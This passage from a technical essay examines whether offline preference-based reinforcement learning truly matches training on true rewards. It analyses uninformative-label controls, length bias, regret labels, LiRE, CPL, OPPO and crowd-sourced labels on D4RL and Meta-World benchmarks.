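Not every low score in these experiments is due to the wrong rewards. On Walker2d medium-expert, deleting the falls is enough to explain CQL's failure with zero rewards. CQL scored 109.3 with the true rewards and 0.8 with zero rewards, but it scored −0.2 with the true rewards once the falls were deleted. The deletion hardly affected ATAC.

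The tuning also favoured the wrong rewards. For every dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each algorithm except the decision transformer, mostly to vary how pessimistic the algorithm was. They kept the setting that scored highest under the true reward and trained ten new agents with it. This gave the wrong-reward policies a little information about the true reward, but at most two bits, because there were at most four settings to choose from.

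Li and colleagues propose an estimate of how strong a dataset's positive bias is:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right\}}.$$

Here Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the returns achieved with the three wrong rewards. With normalised scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, Hopper medium gets 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8 and Hopper medium-replay gets 100/(100 − 48.1) = 1.9. The ratio is 1 if the worst of the three policies scores 0, and infinite if it scores 100.

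Despite its name, the estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. For Walker2d medium, it is 3.7 with ATAC but 1.0 with CQL. It also measures the distance to the best possible policy, whereas a match is judged against the oracle. For HalfCheetah medium with CQL, the estimated bias is low, about 1.7, but policies trained on wrong rewards still reach two thirds to three quarters of the oracle's score because the oracle isn't much better than imitation.

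### Ten comparisons that did matter

Before this work, Shin and colleagues tested D4RL with trivial rewards, replacing every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They trained policies by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With zero rewards, no action turns out better than any other, so AWR becomes plain imitation. The table gives returns rather than normalised scores.

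| Dataset | True rewards | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The trivial rewards come close to the oracle, or beat it, on all four robot datasets, but for different reasons. On HalfCheetah medium, the oracle is no better than imitation, which earned 4,196 in Fu and colleagues' tests. On HalfCheetah expert, the oracle fails, and none of these policies earned more than 511, while an expert earns 12,135. That result does not support Shin and colleagues' conclusion that trivial rewards often give expert performance on expert data.

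On Hopper, a constant reward set to the average acts as a bonus for staying upright, because the average is positive and a robot that falls stops collecting it. This would explain why the constant reward did better than zero reward on all five Hopper datasets.

In the Maze2D tasks, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but in the recorded data it travels between random points all over the maze. Staying within the data therefore doesn't lead it to the target, so these tasks can show whether a policy learns where to go from preference comparisons.

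Shin and colleagues started with five random pairs of segments, labelled without noise, and fitted several reward models. They then repeatedly picked the pair on which the models disagreed most. If a fraction p of the models favours one segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the models are evenly split. On Maze2D-umaze, five pairs chosen this way, or ten comparisons including the initial five, were enough to reach 93.5% of the oracle's performance, on a scale where a random policy is at 0%. (The paper's text mentions 15 comparisons, which is the total after ten chosen pairs.) Choosing pairs at random gave 78.2%. A constant reward reaches 13%, so most of the performance came from the labels. So few comparisons can be enough because the reward depends only on the distance to one point.

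On Hopper medium, the same method reached almost the same figure, 93.6%. But the constant reward, which needs no preference comparisons, reached 104% there, so the learned reward did worse. The two cases look almost the same when the learned reward is compared only with the oracle.

### BRL's matches against wrong rewards

The scores from Li and colleagues suggest what a wrong-reward control for BRL might have found.

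The survival instinct is consistent with part of BRL's results on Hopper and Walker2d. BRL came close to the oracle on the medium-expert data for both tasks. ATAC scored at least 90 on Hopper medium-expert with every wrong reward, so the labels don't need to be very informative for a policy to match the oracle there. BRL fell far behind the oracle on the medium-replay data for both tasks, where length bias is weak and the reward matters more.

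The results on the medium data don't fit this explanation. Length bias is strong there, and ATAC scored between 84% and 111% of its oracle's score with wrong rewards, so BRL should have matched its own oracle easily, but it probably didn't. BRL scored 162 in total on the three robots. If it scored at least 43 on HalfCheetah, as CQL did with wrong rewards, it scored at most 119 on Hopper and Walker2d combined, where its oracle scored 138.

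One possible reason is that BRL's labels can make falling worthwhile, which would make them worse than no labels. Another is that the survival instinct is weaker in some algorithms. With zero rewards on Hopper medium, IQL kept the robot upright for 539 steps, while ATAC kept it upright for 1,000.

Length bias cannot explain the results on HalfCheetah, because all episodes there have the same length. BRL nevertheless matched the oracle on two of the three datasets. On medium-replay, it scored 61.7 against the oracle's 62.6, while CQL with wrong rewards reached at most 38.3. The two papers' implementations differ, since CQL scored only about 48 with the true rewards, but a policy trained on useless labels is unlikely to have scored 61.7. Of all BRL's results, this one best supports the idea that the comparisons held enough information.

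The match on medium-expert is much less convincing. These are the CQL scores that Li and colleagues report for that dataset, with two network designs:

| Network | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Larger | 88.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 42.6 |

With the original network, the policy trained on zero rewards did better than the oracle, which was trained on the true rewards. With the larger network, it reached 86% of the oracle's score. BRL's small lead over the oracle was on this dataset and was most likely obtained with CQL.

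Imitation doesn't explain the zero-reward scores, since it reaches only 36 to 45 on these data. Perhaps the expert acts more consistently than the medium policy, so its actions are easier to identify for an algorithm that favours recorded actions. Choosing the settings by true score may also have raised the scores.

Labels can still lower the score on this dataset. Negated rewards scored about 42, and the reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on BRL's own comparisons scored 43.1. BRL's score of 92 therefore shows that its labels didn't lead CQL away from the expert half of the data, but not that CQL needed them to find it.

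### Datasets on which wrong rewards fail

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* built new datasets because of these problems with D4RL. For its main experiments, it trained policies online on eight Meta-World tasks, stopped when they succeeded about half of the time, and used everything recorded up to that point as the offline dataset. It then confirmed that IQL failed with zero, random and negated rewards.

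Whether the true rewards matter in Meta-World also depends on how researchers record the data. In Li and colleagues' Meta-World data, an episode ended when the robot succeeded, which the algorithm treated as staying at the goal forever, while failed episodes timed out. In their drawer-opening task, CQL succeeded 78% of the time with the true rewards and 84% with negated ones. In the new data for the same task, IQL succeeded every time with the true rewards and never with negated ones. The algorithms differ too, so the recording may not account for the whole difference.

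The table shows success rates in per cent. The last two columns each use 1,000 comparisons, with labels computed from the true rewards. Two segments count as tied if their returns are close.

| Task | True rewards | Zero reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 83.1 |
| Button press behind a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 81.5 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 17.1 | 89.1 |
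| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 59.1 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 90.8 | 75.9 |
| Sweep into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.9 | 99.5 |
| Average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 43.8 | 82.9 |

LiRE, the method that sorts segments into ranked lists, comes within about three points of the oracle on average. The survival instinct cannot explain this, since training with zero rewards scores only 10.3. The gap is this small partly because LiRE beat the oracle by 25 points on the task with a button behind a wall. Without that task, LiRE averages 83.1 and the oracle 90.4.

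Besides using ranked lists, LiRE replaces the ordinary reward model's Bradley–Terry formula. It calculates the probability that a segment is preferred as that segment's predicted return divided by the sum of the two segments' predicted returns, with all rewards kept positive. This widens the differences between high predicted rewards, where the policy has to distinguish good behaviour from the best. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate rose from 40% to 46% with ranked lists alone, to 54% with the new formula alone, and to 75% with both.

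Longer training also helped. When the researchers trained the reward models for 5,000 passes instead of 300 over the same 500 comparisons, the ordinary model rose from 40% to 57%, and the one using ranked lists with the Bradley–Terry formula rose from 46% to 75%. The shorter runs had therefore left some of the information in the labels unused. This supports the distinction between the information comparisons contain and how much of it a method extracts, on data where the labels clearly matter.

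LiRE did not match the oracle everywhere. The researchers also made medium-expert data for three Meta-World tasks by mixing expert behaviour with random behaviour and with expert behaviour from other tasks. With 1,000 comparisons, LiRE averaged 47% on these tasks, against 72% for the oracle and 4% for zero rewards. On a simulated walking humanoid, LiRE earned a return of 104 with 500 comparisons, against 251 for the oracle and 60 for zero rewards. On a simpler walking robot, LiRE earned 822, against 840 for the oracle and 190 for zero rewards. The humanoid result may reflect too few comparisons or poor use of them, but the experiments do not show which.

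### Better reward models, similar policies

If the comparisons contain more information than a good policy needs, a learner should be able to lose some of it without getting a worse policy. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) found something like this on 12 D4RL tasks, including running robots, mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen.

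Zhou and Biyik's paper is mainly about learning a reward from few comparisons. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a range of plausible reward models and updates it after each comparison. A neural network has too many weights to track this range over all of them, so the method varies only 200 numbers, each of which shifts many weights at once. They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty, giving each method 60 comparisons of 50-step segments beyond a small initial set.

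The resulting reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted new preferences, but the policies Zhou and Biyik trained on them with IQL performed about equally well. On average, these policies did as well as the oracle or slightly worse.

This fits the explanation Xu and colleagues proposed, since even the less accurate models were good enough. It would also fit the rival explanation that the policies hardly depended on the rewards. Zhou and Biyik included a zero-reward control. On most tasks, the true rewards gave the best policy, zero rewards gave the worst, and the learned rewards fell in between, so the learned rewards usually contributed something. How much they contributed depends on the gap between the true-reward and zero-reward scores on each task. Where that gap is small, accurate and inaccurate reward models must lead to similar scores.

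### The control that a match needs

To show that training on preferences matches training on true rewards, researchers need a third run to compare with those two. It should use the same algorithm, recorded behaviour and amount of tuning, and treat falls and other episode endings in the same way, but its labels should contain no information about the reward.

The best control for BRL would be to decide the winner of each pair by a coin toss. The labels would still be +1 and −1, so their size relative to the algorithm's pessimistic penalty would stay the same. Zero rewards also remove the information, but they change that relative size. Negated rewards help show how much harm a reward can do, but they still contain all the information in the true rewards. In tasks that can end early, the control should also include a constant reward, because it may reward survival.

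The result can then be expressed as the share of the oracle's advantage that the preferences recover:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{J_{\text{preferences}} - J_{\text{uninformative}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{uninformative}}}.$$

The table applies this to the experiments above that report all three scores. For Shin and colleagues, the uninformative score is the higher of the trivial rewards' scores, on their scale from a random policy to the oracle. For LiRE's datasets, it is the average score with zero reward.

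| Experiment | Uninformative | Preferences | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze, chosen pairs | 12.8 | 93.5 | 100 | 93% |
| Hopper medium, chosen pairs | 103.6 | 93.6 | 100 | No advantage to recover |
| Eight Meta-World tasks, medium-replay, LiRE | 10.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 96% |
| Same data, ordinary reward model | 10.3 | 43.8 | 86.1 | 44% |
| Three Meta-World tasks, medium-expert, LiRE | 3.7 | 47.4 | 71.8 | 64% |
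| Same data, ordinary reward model | 3.7 | 23.9 | 71.8 | 30% |

When the oracle has little or no advantage, as on Hopper medium, the share is meaningless or depends mostly on chance, and the dataset can't be used to test whether preferences are enough. The same may be true of HalfCheetah medium-expert for CQL.

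## How a preference-trained policy can beat the oracle

When the share recovered is above 100%, the policy trained on preferences has beaten the oracle. By the data-processing inequality, synthetic labels computed from returns can't contain more information about the reward than the returns do. But an algorithm may be able to use that information more easily in the form of labels, and labels that draw on something besides the recorded rewards could contain more information. The two runs may also differ in method, or the oracle may have done badly.

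### A reward that is easier to optimise

The best-known case comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Christiano and colleagues trained policies online on eight simulated robot tasks, using labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Averaged over five runs, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward with 700 labels and slightly outperformed them with 1,400.

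Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been "slightly better shaped" than the true one. *Reward shaping* means changing a reward so that it guides the learner towards good behaviour sooner. Suppose a robot must push off the ground before it flies forward, and only the flight earns a reward, of 2. If every clip shows both the push and the flight or neither, rewards of 0 for the push and 2 for the flight fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 1 for each. A reward model that splits the credit rewards the push immediately, whereas with the true reward the algorithm must learn that the push leads to the flight. Clips that end between the push and the flight would show that the push earns nothing, so this kind of shaping depends on such clips being missing from the comparisons.

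Christiano and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread, and averaged several reward models. If the true reward didn't get the same rescaling, the difference in scale could account for part of the lead.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that extra information can make the result worse. They trained a reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of the outcome of comparisons. This model had more information, since the totals determine every comparison. But on the robot tasks, the model trained on comparisons led to much better policies. They think this is because the rewards vary so much in size. If a few clips have totals near 100 and most lie between 0 and 5, an error of 10 on one large clip adds as much to the squared error as an error of 1 on each of a hundred ordinary clips.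 In Atari games, where they used little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Xu, Suresh and colleagues found on D4RL that a learned reward can also be harder to optimise than the true one. The online result doesn't carry over directly to offline learning. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model often failed on behaviour that the policy discovered later. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. An offline algorithm also has all its labels from the start, although its pessimism keeps it closer to the behaviour those labels cover.

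In two tasks, labels from people did better for a different reason: people added knowledge about how to succeed that the reward did not provide in a useful form. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels led to much better policies than synthetic labels did. In the driving game Enduro, a learner that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns a reward. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the resulting policy beat the one that the same algorithm learned from the game's score.

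### Labels that contain the results of planning

A program can also add such knowledge if it compares regret instead of returns. The regret of a single action is the negative of its *advantage*, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where Q\* is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V\* is the return from acting optimally from s onwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

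Suppose a robot has three steps and can start by lunging or crouching. After that, it has no more choices.

| First action | Reward at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Crouch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a label compares only the first steps, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the lunge a 73% chance of being preferred when it uses rewards, and the crouch an 88% chance when it uses advantages. The regret label already includes the result of planning ahead. The reward label reflects only the next reward, so a learner trained on reward labels also needs information about the reward at step 3 and has to plan backwards from it.

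This matters most when recordings are incomplete. If every recording of a crouch stops after the second step, the true rewards in the data are 1 for lunging and 0 for crouching. An oracle that treats the end of the recording as the end of the task will lunge and earn 1, while a policy trained on regret labels will crouch and earn 3.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train a policy on regret labels without a reward model or a value function. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. The strength of the bonus is α. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q\*/α), and V\* is α times the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all actions. Dividing by the sum gives

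$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}} = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},$$

and therefore A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s). The regret model says that the log-odds of preferring one segment to another equal the difference between their summed advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π, for the policy π being trained, gives each segment σ a score:

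$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t).$$

The loss for a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected segment σ⁻ is then

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{S(\sigma^-) - S(\sigma^+)}\right).$$

Training on this loss makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. In the example, the log-odds in favour of crouching are 2. With α = 1, the best-fitting policy crouches about 7.4 (e²) times as often as it lunges. With α = 0.1, the value Hejna and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, it almost always crouches.

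Hejna and colleagues prove that training on unlimited regret labels leads to the optimal policy, but with limited data, many policies can fit equally well. If the dataset compares only two of three actions and each wins half the time, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits as well as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second mostly takes an action absent from the data. They add a form of pessimism by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

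To make the labels, they trained an expert policy for each of six Meta-World tasks until it always succeeded. The expert learned from the true rewards, the recorded behaviour and new experience in the simulator. They then scored every segment of k steps by

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0),$$

using the expert's estimate of V\*. This is the reward earned during the segment plus the change in the value of the robot's position. Without discounting, the first step of the crouch scores 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, and the lunge scores 1 + 0 − 3 = −2.

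These regret labels depend on simulator experience unavailable to an offline oracle, so they can lead to a better policy than the recorded rewards do. The paper doesn't show whether they did, because it has no reward oracle for the same algorithm. With 10,000 comparisons, the new method beat the others in five of the six tasks. The main baseline, IQL with a reward model, was trained on the same regret labels. The new method also consistently beat imitation of the episodes with the highest true returns, but that is a weaker test than a comparison with offline reinforcement learning on the true rewards.

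Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, used the same loss with labels from Gemini, which takes both images and text. They gave Gemini three frames from each segment and a written description of the task, and asked which segment did better. On four Meta-World tasks, policies trained on these labels succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 52% for imitation and 78% for policies trained on labels based on a trained expert. The paper calls the last of these "Oracle", which refers to the source of the labels. Gemini's labels did slightly better than the expert-based ones on one task, sliding a plate (58.7% against 57.0%), but the "Oracle" policy was also trained on preference labels, not on true rewards.

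### Advantage mistaken for reward

A standard reward model assumes that labels compare returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case where the labels compare regret instead. The model then learns the advantage function, which the algorithm treats as a reward.

With an exact advantage function, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. No action has an advantage above zero, so the highest possible total is zero, and a policy reaches it only by always taking a best action. The mistake is also an extreme form of reward shaping, because potential shaping with V\* as the potential turns each action's expected reward into its advantage. In the three-step example, the robot immediately gets −2 for lunging and 0 for crouching, so it can choose correctly without looking ahead.

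Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard online algorithm. It learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 regret labels than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference came from the rewards. However, the test measured learning speed, and in a simple task all three rewards can still lead to the same best policy.

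Errors in a fitted advantage function can also do harm. If the function gives +0.01 to each step of a four-step loop, every lap earns 0.04, and a learner without discounting will circle forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will always try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the fitted function as a reward with choosing the action it rates highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them. Extending some segments past the end of the task, with zero reward, brought the best action's fitted value closer to zero.

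The IQL baseline in Hejna and colleagues' experiments also benefited from this shaping, through the labels it was trained on. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests that the same mechanism may explain why standard reward models did well on labels from people who had learned to judge regret.

### When the method differs as well

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, report that their method, OPPO, outperformed offline algorithms trained on the true rewards. OPPO works in three steps:

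1. One network summarises each recorded trajectory as a list of numbers, z. A second learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions from the states and z.
2. The preference labels move a target summary, z\*, closer to those of preferred trajectories and further from those of rejected ones. They also adjust the first network.
3. To control the robot, the second network receives z\* in place of a recorded summary.

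The baseline most similar to OPPO is the decision transformer. It also learns to reproduce recorded actions, but it uses a desired return, chosen by a person, in place of z. Both use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. CQL, IQL and the imitation baseline use simpler feed-forward networks.

| Dataset | OPPO, preferences | Decision transformer, true rewards | Decision transformer, learned rewards | IQL, true rewards | CQL, true rewards | Imitation |
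|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.0 | 111.0 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 111.0 | 79.6 |
| Hopper medium | 86.3 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 63.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 88.9 | 87.8 | 72.5 | 94.7 | 48.6 | 27.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 105.0 | 109.2 | 109.7 | 109.6 | 98.7 | 36.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 85.0 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 71.7 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 73.9 | 26.7 | 36.9 |
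| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 89.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.4 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 44.4 | 43.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.8 | 39.2 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | 717.7 | 714.5 | 683.0 | 692.6 | 575.2 | 429.2 |

(The paper gives IQL's total as 692.4, but its scores add up to 692.6.)

OPPO beats CQL by 142.5 points in total, but the decision transformer trained on true rewards also beats CQL, by 139.3. Switching from CQL to the decision transformer therefore accounts for nearly all of OPPO's lead. OPPO beats the decision transformer by only 3.2 points in total across nine datasets. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations over its three runs, the standard error of that difference is about 6.7, so the two methods performed about equally well. The decision transformer isn't an exact true-reward version of OPPO either, because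 it has no summary network and does not search for its own target.

The target z\* matters on most datasets. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with the summary of the highest-return recorded trajectory, the total fell to 581.9, and when they used the summary of the worst trajectory, it fell to 448.9. But on HalfCheetah medium, the score was 43.4 with z\*, 42.5 with the best trajectory and 42.4 with the worst, so the labels could hardly have helped there.

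*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also changes the method and the labels together, in tasks where rewards are rare. Its method learns by contrasting successful behaviour with recorded failures and with artificial behaviour from outside the dataset. It substantially outperformed existing offline algorithms, which Qiu, Cui and colleagues attribute to avoiding a value function, since value functions tend to overestimate unfamiliar actions. If the rewards already show which attempts succeeded, the contrasts add no information about the reward. The artificial behaviour makes the method pessimistic by training the policy to avoid actions missing from the dataset.

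### Is a scalar reward an information bottleneck?

Kang and colleagues argue that learning a separate reward can limit a policy, because a scalar reward is a single number for each step and may be an *information bottleneck*. OPPO's summary z contains many numbers, so it can describe how an agent moves as well as how good that movement is.

Their D4RL results give little support to this argument. A program computed the labels from the true rewards, which are scalar, so a scalar reward can express everything in the labels. The decision transformer also did about as well as OPPO when it was given the true rewards. With learned rewards, its total was 34.7 points below OPPO's, because it was 41.8 points behind on Hopper and 7.1 ahead on the other two robots combined. If learning a reward hurts performance on Hopper, errors in the learned reward are a more likely cause than its being scalar. The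 extra detail in z comes from the recorded trajectories, which the oracle also has.

Some preferences do not fit any scalar reward. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of preferring whichever option is better on two features out of three. Suppose three ways of moving have these scores:

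| Way of moving | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. No scalar reward can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Combining several people's preferences by majority vote can produce the same kind of cycle.

Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that this extra freedom makes no difference when the preferences come from a reward. If the strength of each preference equals the difference in reward, the same policies are optimal for both the preferences and the reward. A scalar reward can be limiting when preferences form a cycle, but such a task has no true scalar reward, so there is no reward oracle to beat.

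### A weak or noisy oracle

Shin and colleagues report several cases where a preference-trained policy beat an oracle that had learned very little. They compared five ways of choosing which pairs to label. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the oracle gets 100. The trivial reward is either zero or a constant, whichever did better.

| Dataset | Oracle's return | Trivial reward | Preferences, lowest and highest |
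|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 468 | 106 | 86 and 176 |
| Hopper expert | 572 | 108 | 69 and 122 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 670 | 89 | 86 and 114 |

The score of 176 is less impressive than it looks because it corresponds to a return of about 1,040, less than a tenth of what the HalfCheetah expert earns. A policy trained on a constant reward also beat this oracle.

Taking the highest of the five results also favours preference training. If all five methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would average 1.16 standard deviations above their common mean. Each score is an average of only three runs. Even a single method exactly as good as the oracle would beat it on about half of all datasets by chance.

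Shin and colleagues attribute one of their wins to better shaping. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm moves objects such as a kettle and a microwave, their best method earned 159% of the oracle's return. But the oracle's return was only 0.3, so the gain was about 0.2, and a policy trained with every reward set to zero also earned 0.3 after rounding. Shaping may have helped, but with returns this low and so few runs, chance could also explain the gain.

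An oracle can be weak even when the task clearly requires a reward. LiRE beat the oracle by 25 points at pressing a button behind a wall, which showed that the recorded data allowed a better policy than the oracle.

### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the comparison.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
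|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat both runs many times with new random seeds | The lead shrinks towards zero |
| The oracle gains little from its rewards | Use coin-toss labels or a constant reward | These runs also match or beat the oracle |
| The learned reward is easier to optimise | Rescale the true rewards, or replace each one with the average over its segment | The oracle catches up |
| The labels contain the results of planning | Compute the labels from returns instead of regret | The lead disappears |
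| The method is better | Adapt the new method to use the true rewards | It also beats the old oracle |

More than one cause can apply at once. Regret labels, for example, contain the results of planning and also produce an easier reward. Running the oracle's algorithm with the exact advantages as rewards would show how much of the preference-trained policy's lead comes from information missing from the recorded rewards.

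Chance and a weak oracle are enough to explain BRL's lead on HalfCheetah medium-expert, given that the oracle's scores vary widely and CQL scores well there with zero rewards.

LiRE's win on the button task is harder to explain this way, because policies trained on zero rewards almost always failed there. LiRE's labels came from returns, so they contained no planning, and its policies were trained with IQL, like the oracle. The remaining explanations are chance or a learned reward that is easier to train on. LiRE's formula widens the differences between high rewards, so a good next test would be to stretch the true rewards in the same way and retrain the oracle.

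## When the labels come from people

A person comparing two clips doesn't add up the rewards in each. Human labels can therefore miss some of the information in the rewards, but unlike synthetic labels, they can also add to it. In several experiments, policies trained on human labels were nearly as good as the oracle's. In most of these experiments, though, the labellers were the researchers or people following their instructions, and the goal was close to the one in the reward function.

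### Human labels against true rewards

Shin and colleagues recruited six people to label pairs of segments from Maze2D-medium, a task in which a ball must reach a target. Each person labelled 100 random pairs, and the learner used 15 of these labels, chosen by how much its reward models disagreed. The resulting policies earned between 114.4 and 122.0, compared with 134.6 for the oracle. When the learner could choose from all 600 labels, its policy earned 122.6. A policy trained with every reward set to zero earns 34.5, so the 122.6 policy recovered 88% of the oracle's advantage. The same method did no better with 15 synthetic labels, earning about 122.4. It probably helped that anyone can see how far the ball is from its target.

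*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also tests human labels, but without an oracle for comparison. One of the researchers gave 200 labels for each method on a new dataset for the button-pressing task. LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time and the ordinary reward model 38.0%. The oracle's 88.3% on this task comes from a different dataset, which was probably harder, since the ordinary model succeeded only 9.6% of the time there, even with 500 synthetic labels.

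In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, which took ten minutes or less for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. They trained policies with IQL on the true rewards and on several reward models. Their own reward model is a transformer that reads a segment in order. It gives each step a reward that can depend on the earlier steps, and a weight for how much that step matters to the person's judgement. The table shows average scores, with success rates for the robot arm.

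| Tasks | True rewards | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Both reward models learned from the same labels, so a lack of information in the labels does not explain the ordinary model's low score on AntMaze. The low score also shows that the learned reward mattered on this task. These scores need some caution, because later researchers left AntMaze out of their tests over a critical bug. On Walker2d medium-expert, every method scored between 107 and 111, which leaves no room for better labels to improve the results.

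Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, ran a much larger comparison with about 100 paid crowd workers who had no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The researchers gave them instructions and five worked examples, checked the workers' labels against a small set from experts, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, these steps raised the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%.

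The table adds up the scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using IQL and an ordinary reward model.

| Dataset type | True rewards | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 196.8 | 172.5 | 172.5 |
| Medium-replay | 224.0 | 181.7 | 192.4 |
| Medium-expert | 313.9 | 309.7 | 294.7 |
| Total | 734.7 | 663.9 | 659.6 |

Crowd labels reach 90% of the oracle's total, the same as synthetic labels. As with BRL, the match is closest on medium-expert data. Using human labels instead of synthetic ones therefore made little difference overall, at least with workers who had learned to apply the experts' standard.

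Individual scores are much less stable than these totals. Both groups of researchers trained IQL on Hopper medium-replay with human labels and the same two kinds of reward model, but their results are reversed:

| Experiment | True rewards | Ordinary reward model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 97.4 | 87.1 | 22.7 |

Either reward model can come close to the oracle or fall far behind it. The labels, the code and the random seeds differed, so a single match or failure on this dataset is weak evidence about human labels in general.

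Some of the cases where crowd labels beat the true rewards also have little to do with human judgement. On three expert datasets for a simulated robot hand, CQL scored about 0 with the true rewards and between 103 and 121 with crowd labels. But synthetic labels raised CQL's scores just as much, and IQL scored above 100 with the same true rewards that CQL had failed to use.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a person would prefer one segment with probability P, but a random fraction p of the labels are flipped by mistake. The segment then wins with probability

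$$P' = (1-p)P + p(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

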